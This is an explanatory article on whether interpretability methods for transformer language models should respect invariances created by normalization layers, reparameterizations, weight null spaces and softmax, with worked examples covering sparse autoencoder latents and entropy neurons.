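# Should interpretability methods respect the invariances built into model architectures?

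## What it means for a network to ignore part of an activation

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs, often by examining its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output. A vector has many properties, such as its length, its direction, its largest coordinate and the average of its coordinates, but the network's later layers do not respond to all of them. The next step of the computation removes some properties, and others depend on a choice of internal coordinates that could have been different without changing the output. A method that measures such a property can give a clear, repeatable result that has no bearing on the network's behaviour. Researchers disagree about how strictly interpretability methods should exclude these properties.

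### The transformer block

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the network as a series of additions to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Two kinds of sublayer add to it. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately.

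In most major models, according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, each sublayer receives a normalized copy of the stream. The update is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Fᵢ(N(xᵢ))

where xᵢ is the stream before sublayer i, Fᵢ is the attention or MLP computation, and N is a normalization layer, which divides the vector by its overall size. (Attention also takes in the normalized streams of earlier positions, which the formula leaves out.) This arrangement has the name pre-normalization. Early transformers normalized the output of each block instead.

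The skip path, the plain xᵢ in the formula, bypasses N. The stream itself therefore never undergoes normalization between blocks, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out, and its norm grows with depth. "Norm" here means the Euclidean length of the vector, written ‖x‖, and has to be kept apart from the normalization layer N. After the last sublayer the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix U:

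logits = U N(x)

The network computes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Probes, attribution, patching and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that predicts a property of the input from an activation. To probe for sentiment, a researcher collects activations from positive and negative sentences, trains the probe to separate them, and reports its accuracy on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the activation correlates with the label but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, not that the model uses the information.

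An attribution method divides responsibility for an output among inputs or internal components. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it as a method that takes a network, an input and a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and returns one number per input feature. In a transformer, the components can be sublayers. Because the residual stream is a sum, each sublayer makes its own direct contribution to a logit, provided the researcher holds the final normalization's divisor constant.

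In patching, a researcher replaces one of a model's activations with the value it took on another input, lets the computation continue, and measures the change in the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) ran a sound classification model on a recording of rain and replaced the output of its first feed-forward module with that module's output on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and that became the model's answer.

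A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes scores z = ReLU(Ex + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + c. In the version Cirillo and colleagues describe, training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of the scores, which pushes most of them to zero. Each dictionary element is called a latent, and researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that SAEs decompose the activations that go into and come out of the network's mechanisms but don't describe the mechanisms themselves.

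Patching and attribution both use the computation that follows the activation. Fitting an ordinary probe, or an SAE with the training objective above, does not depend on the later weights, so either can pick up a property that those weights discard.

### Inert variation and reparameterization

Two different situations go under the heading of "the network does not care about this property", and many arguments about invariance run them together.

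A change in an activation from h to h′ is inert if, with the weights fixed, g(h′) = g(h), where g is the function computed by the rest of the network. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the simple example of f(z) = |z|, which returns the same value for z and −z, so the sign of z is inert.

In a reparameterization, the weights and activations change together while the input-output function stays the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write this condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x, where θ is the weights and g is a transformation acting on them. For example, the two-layer linear network W₂W₁x computes the same function as (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x for any invertible matrix G, but its hidden activation changes from W₁x to GW₁x. Transformers can be reparameterized in the same way. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using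 Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of an attention head, where the value and output matrices affect the result only through their product, so many different pairs of matrices implement the same head.

A network with a two-dimensional activation can show both. Its input is (u₁, u₂). A writing layer produces the activation h = (3u₁, 4u₂), a normalization step divides h by its length, and a reading layer with weights w = (2, 1) produces the output, w·h/‖h‖. For the input (1, 1), the activation is (3, 4), which has length 5. The normalized activation is therefore (0.6, 0.8), and the output is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

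| Change | Activation | Reading weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Double the activation, keep the weights | (6, 8) | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Swap the coordinates and flip one sign, keep the weights | (4, −3) | (2, 1) | 1.0 |
| Swap and flip, and rewrite both layers to match | (4, −3) | (1, −2) | 2.0 |

Doubling the activation is an inert variation, but swapping its coordinates halves the output if the reading weights stay the same. The swap is harmless only when the writing layer produces (4u₂, −3u₁) and the reading weights become (1, −2). The original and modified networks then give the same output for every input, because they add the same two products in reverse order and the two minus signs cancel.

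Calling the length of h inert means that a single network's output does not depend on it. The swap relates two networks that compute the same function in different coordinates, and it does not make the direction of h irrelevant in either network.

In a residual stream, the length of an activation can affect the network's output even if the next sublayer ignores it. Suppose that a sublayer now sits between the activation and the final normalization, and that for this input it adds (1, −1). The stream goes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), and the output is 2.2. If the stream is doubled to (6, 8) before the sublayer, the sublayer still adds (1, −1), because it receives a normalized copy. The sum is then (7, 7), and the output is about 2.12. The output changes because whatever later sublayers add is smaller relative to a longer stream.

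Doubling the update as well gives (8, 6) and brings the output back to 2.2, but this requires changing the weights, so it is a reparameterization. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) gives the general method, which is to multiply the embedding and every block's output weights by one positive factor. This rescales the whole stream and preserves the function. A factor that varies with depth also requires a multiplier on the skip path, which the ordinary pre-normalization block does not have.

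### Invariant and equivariant results

What a method should do in each situation depends on what has changed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) defines two useful terms for models whose predictions stay the same under certain transformations of the input. An explanation e is invariant under a transformation T if e(Tx) = e(x). It is equivariant if e(Tx) = T′e(x), where T′ is the matching transformation of the explanation. Their example is a classifier of heartbeat recordings whose prediction stays the same when the recording shifts in time. A list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction should be identical for the shifted recording, while a map of the important parts of the signal should shift with it.

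An interpretability method should be invariant to inert variation in activations. The toy network without the extra sublayer treats (3, 4) and (6, 8) alike, so if a method gives different accounts of how the network uses the two vectors, at least one account is wrong. Equivariance is not enough, because a result that doubles when the vector doubles still distinguishes vectors that the network treats alike. No rewritten set of weights would justify the doubling.

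The demand that interpretability methods respect a network's invariances applies to claims about the network's computation. Someone can still measure the lengths of activation vectors and report them correctly, even if those lengths don't affect the network's output.

Some results should be invariant under reparameterization, and others should be equivariant. A probe's accuracy and the number of dimensions that a set of activations occupies are single numbers that should be the same before and after reparameterization. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, states this requirement as T(XR, AR) = T(X, A), where X and A hold the activations for a retrieved text and for an answer, R is any change of coordinates that the architecture allows, and T is the statistic. Karasan treats the condition as necessary for interpreting T as a property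 of the model's function or of the retrieved text.

A direction or a neuron index depends on the coordinates. The reading direction in the toy network is (2, 1) in one version and (1, −2) in the other. Both are correct, and a method that returned the same pair of numbers for both versions would be wrong about one of them. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) points out that coordinate 17 in one released model can be minus coordinate 203 in another while both compute the same function. An intervention that raises the first must then lower the second to have the same effect. The paper's test for a claim about named coordinates is to relabel the model, confirm that its behaviour has not changed, and check that the new claim matches the original after mapping the labels back.

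Both ideas have a precedent in the axioms Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for input attribution. Sensitivity(b) requires zero attribution for any variable on which the function does not depend. Implementation Invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks with equal outputs on all inputs. Two popular methods of the time, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violated Implementation Invariance because they replace gradients with finite differences. The chain rule ensures that gradients do not depend on a function's intermediate steps, but it does not generally hold for finite differences. Plain invariance was enough for these axioms because they concern features such as pixels, which, unlike hidden activations, have the same coordinates whatever network processes them.

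### Exact and approximate invariance

The equalities above are exact in algebra, but computers round numbers. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of seven models in 32-bit arithmetic and found that the logits moved by at most about 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, whose normalization layers do not permit it, moved them by more than 100. The gap leaves little doubt about which changes preserve the function. In lower-precision bf16, however, accumulated rounding alone makes the rescaling from *Gathered, Not Admitted* drift by roughly 3%. An error that large could be mistaken for a real failure of invariance, or hide one.

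A property can also have almost no effect for reasons unrelated to rounding, as the fall from 2.2 to 2.12 showed. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, measured this in a trained model by exchanging parts of activations between random pairs of tokens. Exchanging the directions changed the output distribution 219 times as much as exchanging the norms at the same layer. This is strong evidence that direction dominates the computation, although norm still has a small effect.

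The threshold below which a method may disregard an effect is partly a matter of choice. Bushnaq and colleagues propose treating two settings of the weights as equivalent when their outputs on the training data differ by less than a chosen noise level. They consider how to choose that level an open problem, but for comparing models trained from different random starting points, they suggest a level close to the variation among those models.

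### A latent that fires on length

The standard SAE encoder scores an activation by its inner product with a latent's encoder direction, so the score is the activation's length times its cosine with that direction. Suppose a latent has encoder direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) points exactly that way and scores 5. The activation (6, 8) scores 10, although the toy network gives the same output for both. The activation (10, 0) has a cosine of only 0.6 but still scores 6. If the latent turns on above 5.5, it stays off for (3, 4) even though the direction matches perfectly, and turns on for (10, 0), which matches poorly but is longer.

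Naihin and Stambler found latents of this kind in trained SAEs. They fire on long activations mostly regardless of content, and the next sublayer divides the length out. A researcher who labels such a latent from the texts that activate it may conclude that the model uses a concept that plays no part in its computation. The latent still serves the SAE's training objective, which requires the decoder to reconstruct the activation at its full length.

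*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026 position paper) presents arguments for and against requiring methods to disregard length and every other property that later layers discard. The argument for this requirement, from Barbiero and colleagues, is that if two internal descriptions are transformations of each other and give the same behaviour, any difference between the resulting explanations reflects the interpreter's choice of representation. The objection is that it is not yet clear from the principle how violations make existing methods fail, and that a preference for symmetries people find interpretable could hide structure that affects behaviour. When Naihin and Stambler reduced the role of length in the encoder's score, single latents became better detectors on seven of eight classification tasks but worse on sentiment, which gives the objection some support.

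## What normalization layers discard, and what they keep

Transformers usually normalize the residual stream with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced LayerNorm to stabilize and speed up training, especially in recurrent networks. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm, a version that reduces computation by not subtracting the mean. Most current language models use RMSNorm.

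### The formulas and their invariances

For an activation x with d entries, RMSNorm computes

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, g is the gain, and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean x̄ from every entry and adds a learned bias b. With 𝟏 for the vector whose entries all equal 1, the formula in *Flat oceans* (2026) is

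LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − x̄𝟏) / √(‖x − x̄𝟏‖²/d + ε) + b

The gain and bias are weights with the same values for every input, so they cannot restore what the subtraction and division remove.

Suppose first that ε is zero. Multiplying x by a positive number c also multiplies ‖x‖ by c, so c cancels in RMSNorm. In LayerNorm the mean also scales by c, so the centred vector x − x̄𝟏 and its length do too, and c cancels again. Ba and colleagues proved this invariance for LayerNorm and noted that batch normalization, which computes its statistics over many examples, lacks it. A negative c reverses the sign of the normalized vector, so x and −x remain distinct.

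When ε is positive, dividing the numerator and denominator by c gives

RMSNorm(cx) = g ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε/c²)

Rescaling the activation therefore has the same effect as changing ε, which is usually tiny. Naihin and Stambler report a typical norm of about 58 at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, where activations have 4,096 entries, so the average squared entry is about 0.82. If ε is 10⁻⁶, doubling such an activation changes the normalized vector by less than one part in a million. At layer 8 of Mistral-7B, where the typical norm is only 6.3, the change is about four parts in 100,000 with the same ε.

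LayerNorm's invariance to the mean does not depend on ε. Adding k to every entry raises the mean by k, and

(x + k𝟏) − (x̄ + k)𝟏 = x − x̄𝟏

The numerator and denominator both contain only this centred vector, so the output is exactly the same. RMSNorm has no such invariance, as a three-dimensional example shows (with gain 1, bias 0 and ε = 0):

| Activation | After RMSNorm | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
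| (1, 2, 6) | (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |
| Doubled: (2, 4, 12) | (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |
| 10 added to each entry: (11, 12, 16) | (0.83, 0.91, 1.21) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |

These invariances apply to the vector that enters the normalization layer. Ba and colleagues originally placed LayerNorm after a weight matrix, so multiplying the matrix by a positive constant had no effect. In a pre-normalization transformer, each sublayer's input weights come after the normalization, so doubling them doubles the result of the multiplication and generally changes the output.

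### The vectors that remain

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) separates LayerNorm into two geometric steps. Subtracting the mean projects the activation onto the hyperplane perpendicular to 𝟏, which contains all vectors with zero mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales the result to length √d. RMSNorm performs only the scaling.

Before the gain is applied, the possible outputs of RMSNorm form a sphere of radius √d, which has d − 1 dimensions. For LayerNorm, *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) derives a sphere of the same radius inside the zero-mean hyperplane, with d − 2 dimensions. The gain generally stretches either sphere into an ellipsoid, and LayerNorm's bias shifts the ellipsoid away from the origin. A positive ε puts the outputs just inside these surfaces. The toy network in the previous section divides by length without subtracting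 the mean because, in two dimensions, LayerNorm would leave only the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which show only which entry is larger.

RMSNorm discards the length of its input vector, which is only one of 4,096 degrees of freedom in Qwen3-8B. The vector's direction can be recovered from the output if no entry of the gain is zero. But the length can vary a great deal from token to token, and any method based on inner products or distances depends on it.

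LayerNorm discards everything that RMSNorm discards, and the mean as well. Naihin and Stambler found that their cosine-scored SAEs lost their advantage in the deep layers of LayerNorm models. To explain this, they suggest that the mean of the residual stream carries information about its norm into the sublayers, though they call the question open. The mean can't do this, because LayerNorm subtracts it before the sublayer receives its input.

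Scale invariance applies to the activation as a whole. The post *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* uses it to simplify the analysis of MLPs. An MLP with ReLU units divides its input space into regions and applies a different affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) in each. Without normalization, positive multiples of one vector could fall in different regions, but LayerNorm sends them all to the same point, so the MLP applies the same map to each. The argument does not apply to models without normalization, such as the version of GPT-2 discussed in the section on attribution.

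A commenter on that post pointed out, and its author agreed, that an activation usually contains many features at once, so increasing one of them changes the direction of the total. If the first coordinate of (3, 4) rises to 6, the normalized vector moves from (0.60, 0.80) to (0.83, 0.55). The second coordinate shrinks after normalization even though its original value is still 4. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) overlooks this when it argues that, because direction matters more than scale, one coordinate can grow very large without much changing the next block's computation. Scale invariance alone doesn't guarantee that, since raising the first coordinate to 300 in this example would turn the direction almost completely towards (1, 0).

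### Length in the middle of the network

In a pre-normalization model with LayerNorm, the mean of the residual stream doesn't affect the model's output at any depth. If k𝟏 is added to the stream, it stays there as later sublayers add their outputs, but each later LayerNorm removes it from the copy that it normalizes. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) uses this fact to convert LayerNorm models into RMSNorm models that compute the same function. The conversion subtracts the mean from the embedding and from every sublayer's output. This keeps the stream's mean at zero, so the two normalization formulas give the same result.

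Length behaves differently, as we saw in the toy network with an extra sublayer. Suppose the streams for two tokens are (3, 4) and (6, 8), and an MLP adds the same update, (5, 0), to both.

| Stream before the update | Stream after adding (5, 0) | New direction | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (8, 4) | (0.894, 0.447) | 27° |
| (6, 8) | (11, 8) | (0.809, 0.588) | 17° |

The longer stream turns less, so the next sublayer receives different inputs for the two tokens.

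For a stream x, an update u and a positive factor c, and ignoring ε, the general rule is

N(cx + u) = N(x + u/c)

Making the residual stream at one position c times as long has the same effect on the network's output as dividing every later update at that position by c. As c grows, the later updates stop mattering, and the logits at that position approach U N(x), the result of applying the final normalization and unembedding directly to the mid-network stream x, a method called the logit lens.

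Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a sublayer cannot scale its output to the stream's length at each token, because the normalized copy it receives contains no information about that length. At best it can match the average length, which makes its output too small for some tokens and too large for others.

The stream's length has no effect on the output, apart from ε, only at the point just before the final normalization, because nothing is added to the stream after the last sublayer. Some neurons affect the output through the final normalization, as the next section explains, but they do so by adding a component that changes the stream's direction.

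In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured how the length of mid-network activations affects a model during steering, which pushes activations towards a concept such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three quarters of the way through each model, they rotated the activations to a fixed cosine with the concept direction, then multiplied their length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. At a cosine of 0.7, increasing the factor from 1.0 to 1.2 improved perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by roughly 1.8 times. Scores on the steered concept stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the factors.

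Since the direction was the same in each comparison, the change in perplexity must come from length. By the rule above, multiplying the length by 1.2 has the same effect as dividing every later addition at the steered positions by 1.2. Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that a longer activation has more room for information other than the steered concept, but their experiment does not test this. It also provides little evidence about ordinary activations, because a cosine of 0.7 is a very strong intervention.

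### Swapping directions and lengths between tokens

Naihin and Stambler instead tested ordinary activations, swapping directions and norms between 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts at each of three layers of Qwen3-8B. They measured the KL divergence between the original and altered output distributions, which is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The ratio of 219 in the previous section comes from the middle layer, and the ratio rises steeply with depth.

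A second test used much larger changes in norm. Naihin and Stambler either replaced a token's direction with a random one or kept the direction and multiplied the norm by a factor between 0.5 and 5. The table gives the KL divergence from changing the direction divided by the KL divergence from changing the norm.

| Test | Layer 9 | Layer 18 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap between random tokens | 87 | 219 | 2,560 |
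| Random direction, or norm multiplied by 0.5 to 5 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 11.6 |

The swap shows that, for differences of the size found between random tokens, direction accounts for nearly all of the effect on the output. It does not show that length has no effect, or that the model is 219 times as sensitive to direction as to length. The two interventions differ in size, because swapping directions replaces everything the activation represents about its token, whereas swapping lengths changes one number, possibly by a small amount. With large changes in length, the ratio at layer 18 falls from 219 to 3.5, and in another patching test in the same paper it is about 10. This suggests that length usually has a small effect because it usually varies within a limited range, and that a method that increases length several-fold will alter the output substantially.

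The paper offers two explanations for the rise with depth. The first is that fewer sublayers remain through which length can influence direction, as the rule for N(cx + u) predicts. The second is that RMSNorm progressively erases magnitude from the inputs to the sublayers. This second explanation is harder to accept, because each RMSNorm, whether at layer 9 or layer 27, completely removes the length from its own copy of the stream and leaves the stream itself unchanged.

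### How norms grow with depth

The typical norm in Qwen3-8B rises from about 58 at layer 9 to 407 at layer 27. Growth of this kind follows from repeated addition:

‖x + u‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·u + ‖u‖²

The norm increases unless the update points far enough against the existing stream that the middle term outweighs the last. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers L independent contributions of length 1. Their sum has an expected squared length of L, so its length is about √L. After 100 such contributions, a layer's output must have a length of about 10 to match the existing stream.

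Residual stream norms in trained models can grow faster than this. Figliolia and Millidge note that early in training, when the updates point in roughly the same direction as the original embedding, growth can be close to linear in the number of layers. The post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports exponential growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, or a factor of about eight over its 48 layers. Its preferred explanation is that models have difficulty cancelling features already in the stream but can easily overshadow them by writing new ones 4.5% larger. The two Qwen3-8B figures imply a higher rate for that model, about 11% per layer.

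Later sublayers could keep pace by producing larger outputs. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that this requires larger weights, which the usual training penalty on weight size (weight decay) discourages. They used ten maths problems to measure the norm of each layer's contribution relative to the norm of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

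A layer whose updates have a low relative norm can still be important. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of the model, later layers' computations changed little, but the output predictions changed about as much as when they skipped earlier layers. Relative norm measures how far an update can turn the stream as a whole, but even a small turn can change a logit if the update lies along a direction that the unembedding weights heavily.

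The residual stream's growth matters for any method that compares raw activations from different depths. In Qwen3-8B, a contribution of length 20 is about a third as long as a typical residual stream vector at layer 9 and about a twentieth as long at layer 27. An analysis that treats the two contributions as equal overstates how much the later one can change the stream's direction.

Length also affects training. The derivative of x/‖x‖ is (I − x̂x̂ᵀ)/‖x‖, where I is the identity matrix and x̂ is the direction of x. It is zero along x, because of scale invariance, and shrinks in every other direction as the norm grows. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* accordingly describes the stream's magnitude as nearly free to vary in the forward computation but important for the gradients during training.

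### Other placements of normalization

The results so far depend on where the normalization layers sit. The original transformer used post-normalization, which *Peri-LN* (2025) writes as

xᵢ₊₁ = N(xᵢ + Fᵢ(xᵢ))

Here the normalization acts on the stream itself. The length of the sum inside the brackets has no effect at any depth, because nothing bypasses N. The normalized vector lies on the sphere or ellipsoid described above, so its direction determines its length. If a researcher doubled that vector, the next sublayer would receive the doubled version and could respond differently. Pre-normalization models leave the stream free to grow, which is why they need the extra normalization, described in *Transformers without Tears* (2019), before the model's output.

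Some recent models normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer, an arrangement known as Peri-LN or sandwich normalization:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + N(Fᵢ(N(xᵢ)))

The length of a sublayer's raw output now has no effect either, because the outer normalization replaces it with a size that depends on the learned gain. The stream still bypasses both normalization layers, so its length still determines the weight of later updates. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the size of the hidden states in this design grows at most linearly with depth, whereas plain pre-normalization has no such bound. Tokens can still differ in length. Aparin and Gaintseva found much more variation in norm in Gemma-2, which normalizes sublayer outputs, than in the Llama and Qwen models, and they suspect its normalization is the cause.

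Other remedies adjust the scale of each layer's input or output. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists one called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of layer ℓ by 1/√(ℓ + 1). This limits growth without changing which properties are inert, because the multiplier is the same for every token.

Figliolia and Millidge designed an architecture in which mid-network length no longer affects direction. They scale each update in proportion to the stream's current length. In the example above, the token with stream (6, 8) would receive (10, 0) instead of (5, 0) and arrive at (16, 8), which has the same direction as (8, 4). This version was unstable in training because updates that pointed along the stream compounded from layer to layer, so they also remove the part of each update that is parallel to the stream. Their model tracks the length separately and uses it at the output to control how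 sharply the probabilities concentrate on the likeliest tokens. Length therefore does not affect any sublayer but does affect the final prediction, unlike the length at the end of an ordinary transformer.

Query-key normalization prevents the lengths of an attention head's query and key vectors from affecting its attention weights. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to, and a softmax turns their inner products into attention weights. In the standard design, these weights depend on the query's length. If the inner products for two positions are 1 and 2, the softmax gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.73. Doubling the query doubles both inner products and changes the weights to 0.12 and 0.88. Query-key normalization divides each query and key by its length before the inner product, so doubling the query has no effect. The head's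 output still depends on the lengths of the value vectors, which carry the information that the head moves between positions.

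## Directions that later weights cannot read

A normalization layer of a given type always discards the same properties. Weight matrices also discard information, but what they discard depends on what the model has learned. The directions that a matrix W maps to zero form its null space:

N(W) = {v : Wv = 0}

If v is in the null space of W, then W(h + v) = Wh for every activation h, so adding v changes nothing that depends only on Wh. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) maps (1, 1) to zero because the products of weights and entries, though not zero, cancel when added. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore regard a null-space change as harmless to claims about the whole multiplication but possibly harmful to claims about individual weights.

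### Exact and approximate null spaces

Any matrix with more columns than rows has a nontrivial null space, meaning that it maps some nonzero vectors to zero. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden space. Changing the activations along these directions has no effect on the rest of the model, because only the output matrix takes the activations as input.

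The residual stream has many readers, and a direction in it is inert only if none of them responds to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small after layer 8. They found none that all the later components map to zero, or even all the later attention heads' query matrices. (The all-ones direction is a special case, since LayerNorm removes it first.)

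The unembedding matrix U has far more rows than columns, 50,257 against 768 in GPT-2 Small, so it need not have a null space at all. It can still have directions that it nearly ignores, which researchers find by singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as

U = PΣQᵀ

The columns q₁, q₂, … of Q are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream, and Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. Multiplying qᵢ by U gives a vector of length σᵢ, so qᵢ is an exact null direction if σᵢ is zero and an approximate one if σᵢ is very small.

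Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding drop almost to zero around the 755th of 768. They treated the last 12 directions as an effective null space. In LLaMA2 7B they used the last 40, about 1% of its directions. The cut-off is a choice, because a direction below it can still affect the logits if the residual stream has a large enough component along it. The size of the effect is the singular value times the size of that component.

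Training settings affect the size of the effective null space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so. They hypothesize that dropout encourages redundant encoding, which leaves some directions unused.

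### Shifts that a softmax removes

The softmax adds another invariance. Adding a constant k to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by eᵏ, so

softmax(z + k𝟏) = softmax(z)

Adding the same number to every logit changes the individual logits but not the differences between them, so the softmax gives the same probabilities. For example, logits of 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, and so do logits of 11 and 12. Moving the final activations along a direction that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect on the probabilities, even though U does not map that direction to zero. Subtracting the mean of each column of U puts such directions in its null space. Stolfo and colleagues centre U this way first, and they judge a neuron's direct effect by how much it varies across tokens.

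The same argument applies to attention. Leaving out the usual scaling, the score that position i gives to position j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · (W_K xⱼ + b) = qᵢ · W_K xⱼ + qᵢ · b

where qᵢ is the query, W_K is the key matrix, xⱼ is the normalized stream at position j, and b is the key bias. The last term is the same for every j, so the softmax over positions removes it. More generally, adding any one vector to all of a head's keys has no effect. A bias in the query does matter, because its inner product with the key differs from position to position.

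This result is exact only if the model does not use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. Suppose the query is (1, 2) and the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are 1 and 2, and a key bias of (3, 0) raises both by 3. Now suppose the embeddings rotate the second key by 90 degrees relative to the query and leave the first key unchanged. Without the bias, the second key becomes (−1, 0) and the scores are 1 and −1, so the first position receives 88% of the attention. With the bias, the rotation also turns the second key's bias into (0, 3), which adds 6 to the second score, while the first score still rises by only 3. The scores become 4 and 5, and the second position receives 73% of the attention.

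### Entropy neurons

It is tempting to conclude that the unembedding's null space has no effect on the output. However, the unembedding multiplies the normalized stream, and the normalization's divisor depends on every direction. Write the final stream as x = r + n, where n lies in the null space and r is perpendicular to it. With RMSNorm, the gain folded into U and ε left out, the logits are

logits = √d · U r / √(‖r‖² + ‖n‖²)

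The null-space part n disappears from the numerator but remains in the denominator. If r has length 3 and n has length 4, the whole vector has length 5, so the logits are 60% of what they would be without n. Logits of 5 and 0 become 3 and 0, and the probability of the more likely token falls from 99.3% to 95.3%, but the order of the tokens stays the same. This is compatible with scale invariance, because adding n changes the direction of the stream as well as its length.

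*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identified neurons that appear to work this way. Training usually penalizes large weights, so a neuron with large output weights is probably useful. One neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model had the 15th-largest weights of any neuron, yet its direct effect on the logits varied less across tokens than any other neuron's. Fixing its activation at higher values sharply increased the final normalization's divisor. It also raised the output's entropy (how widely the probabilities are spread) but hardly changed the rank of the correct token.

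The paper called this an entropy neuron. It also found a neuron in the previous layer that lowers entropy and writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886). It cautioned that forcing a neuron to a chosen value does not show that the model uses the neuron to express uncertainty. It also reported that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy. The formula above allows for this because, if n already points the other way, the neuron's output shortens n at first.

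Stolfo and colleagues separated the two routes by ablation. They set a neuron's activation to its average value and measured the absolute change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the ablation while holding the final normalization's divisor at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect. These six neurons wrote almost entirely into the effective null space.

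About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect passes through the divisor in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% does in Pythia and Gemma 2B. An analysis that holds the divisor constant would therefore miss most of their effect in the first three models.

The effect also appears in ordinary processing. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row, which makes the second copy easy to predict. One entropy neuron became more active during the second copy, and capping its activation at its average from the first copy cut the output's entropy by up to 70%. On natural text with short repeated phrases, the reduction was up to 20%. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

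*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides another test by studying GPT-2 models with their LayerNorm removed, which leaves these neurons no divisor to act on. Ablating the top three neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium changed entropy far more than loss, as the mechanism predicts. The ablated model's entropy then matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but a gap of about 0.06 in loss remained. The paper concludes that the overconfidence of models without LayerNorm has further causes.

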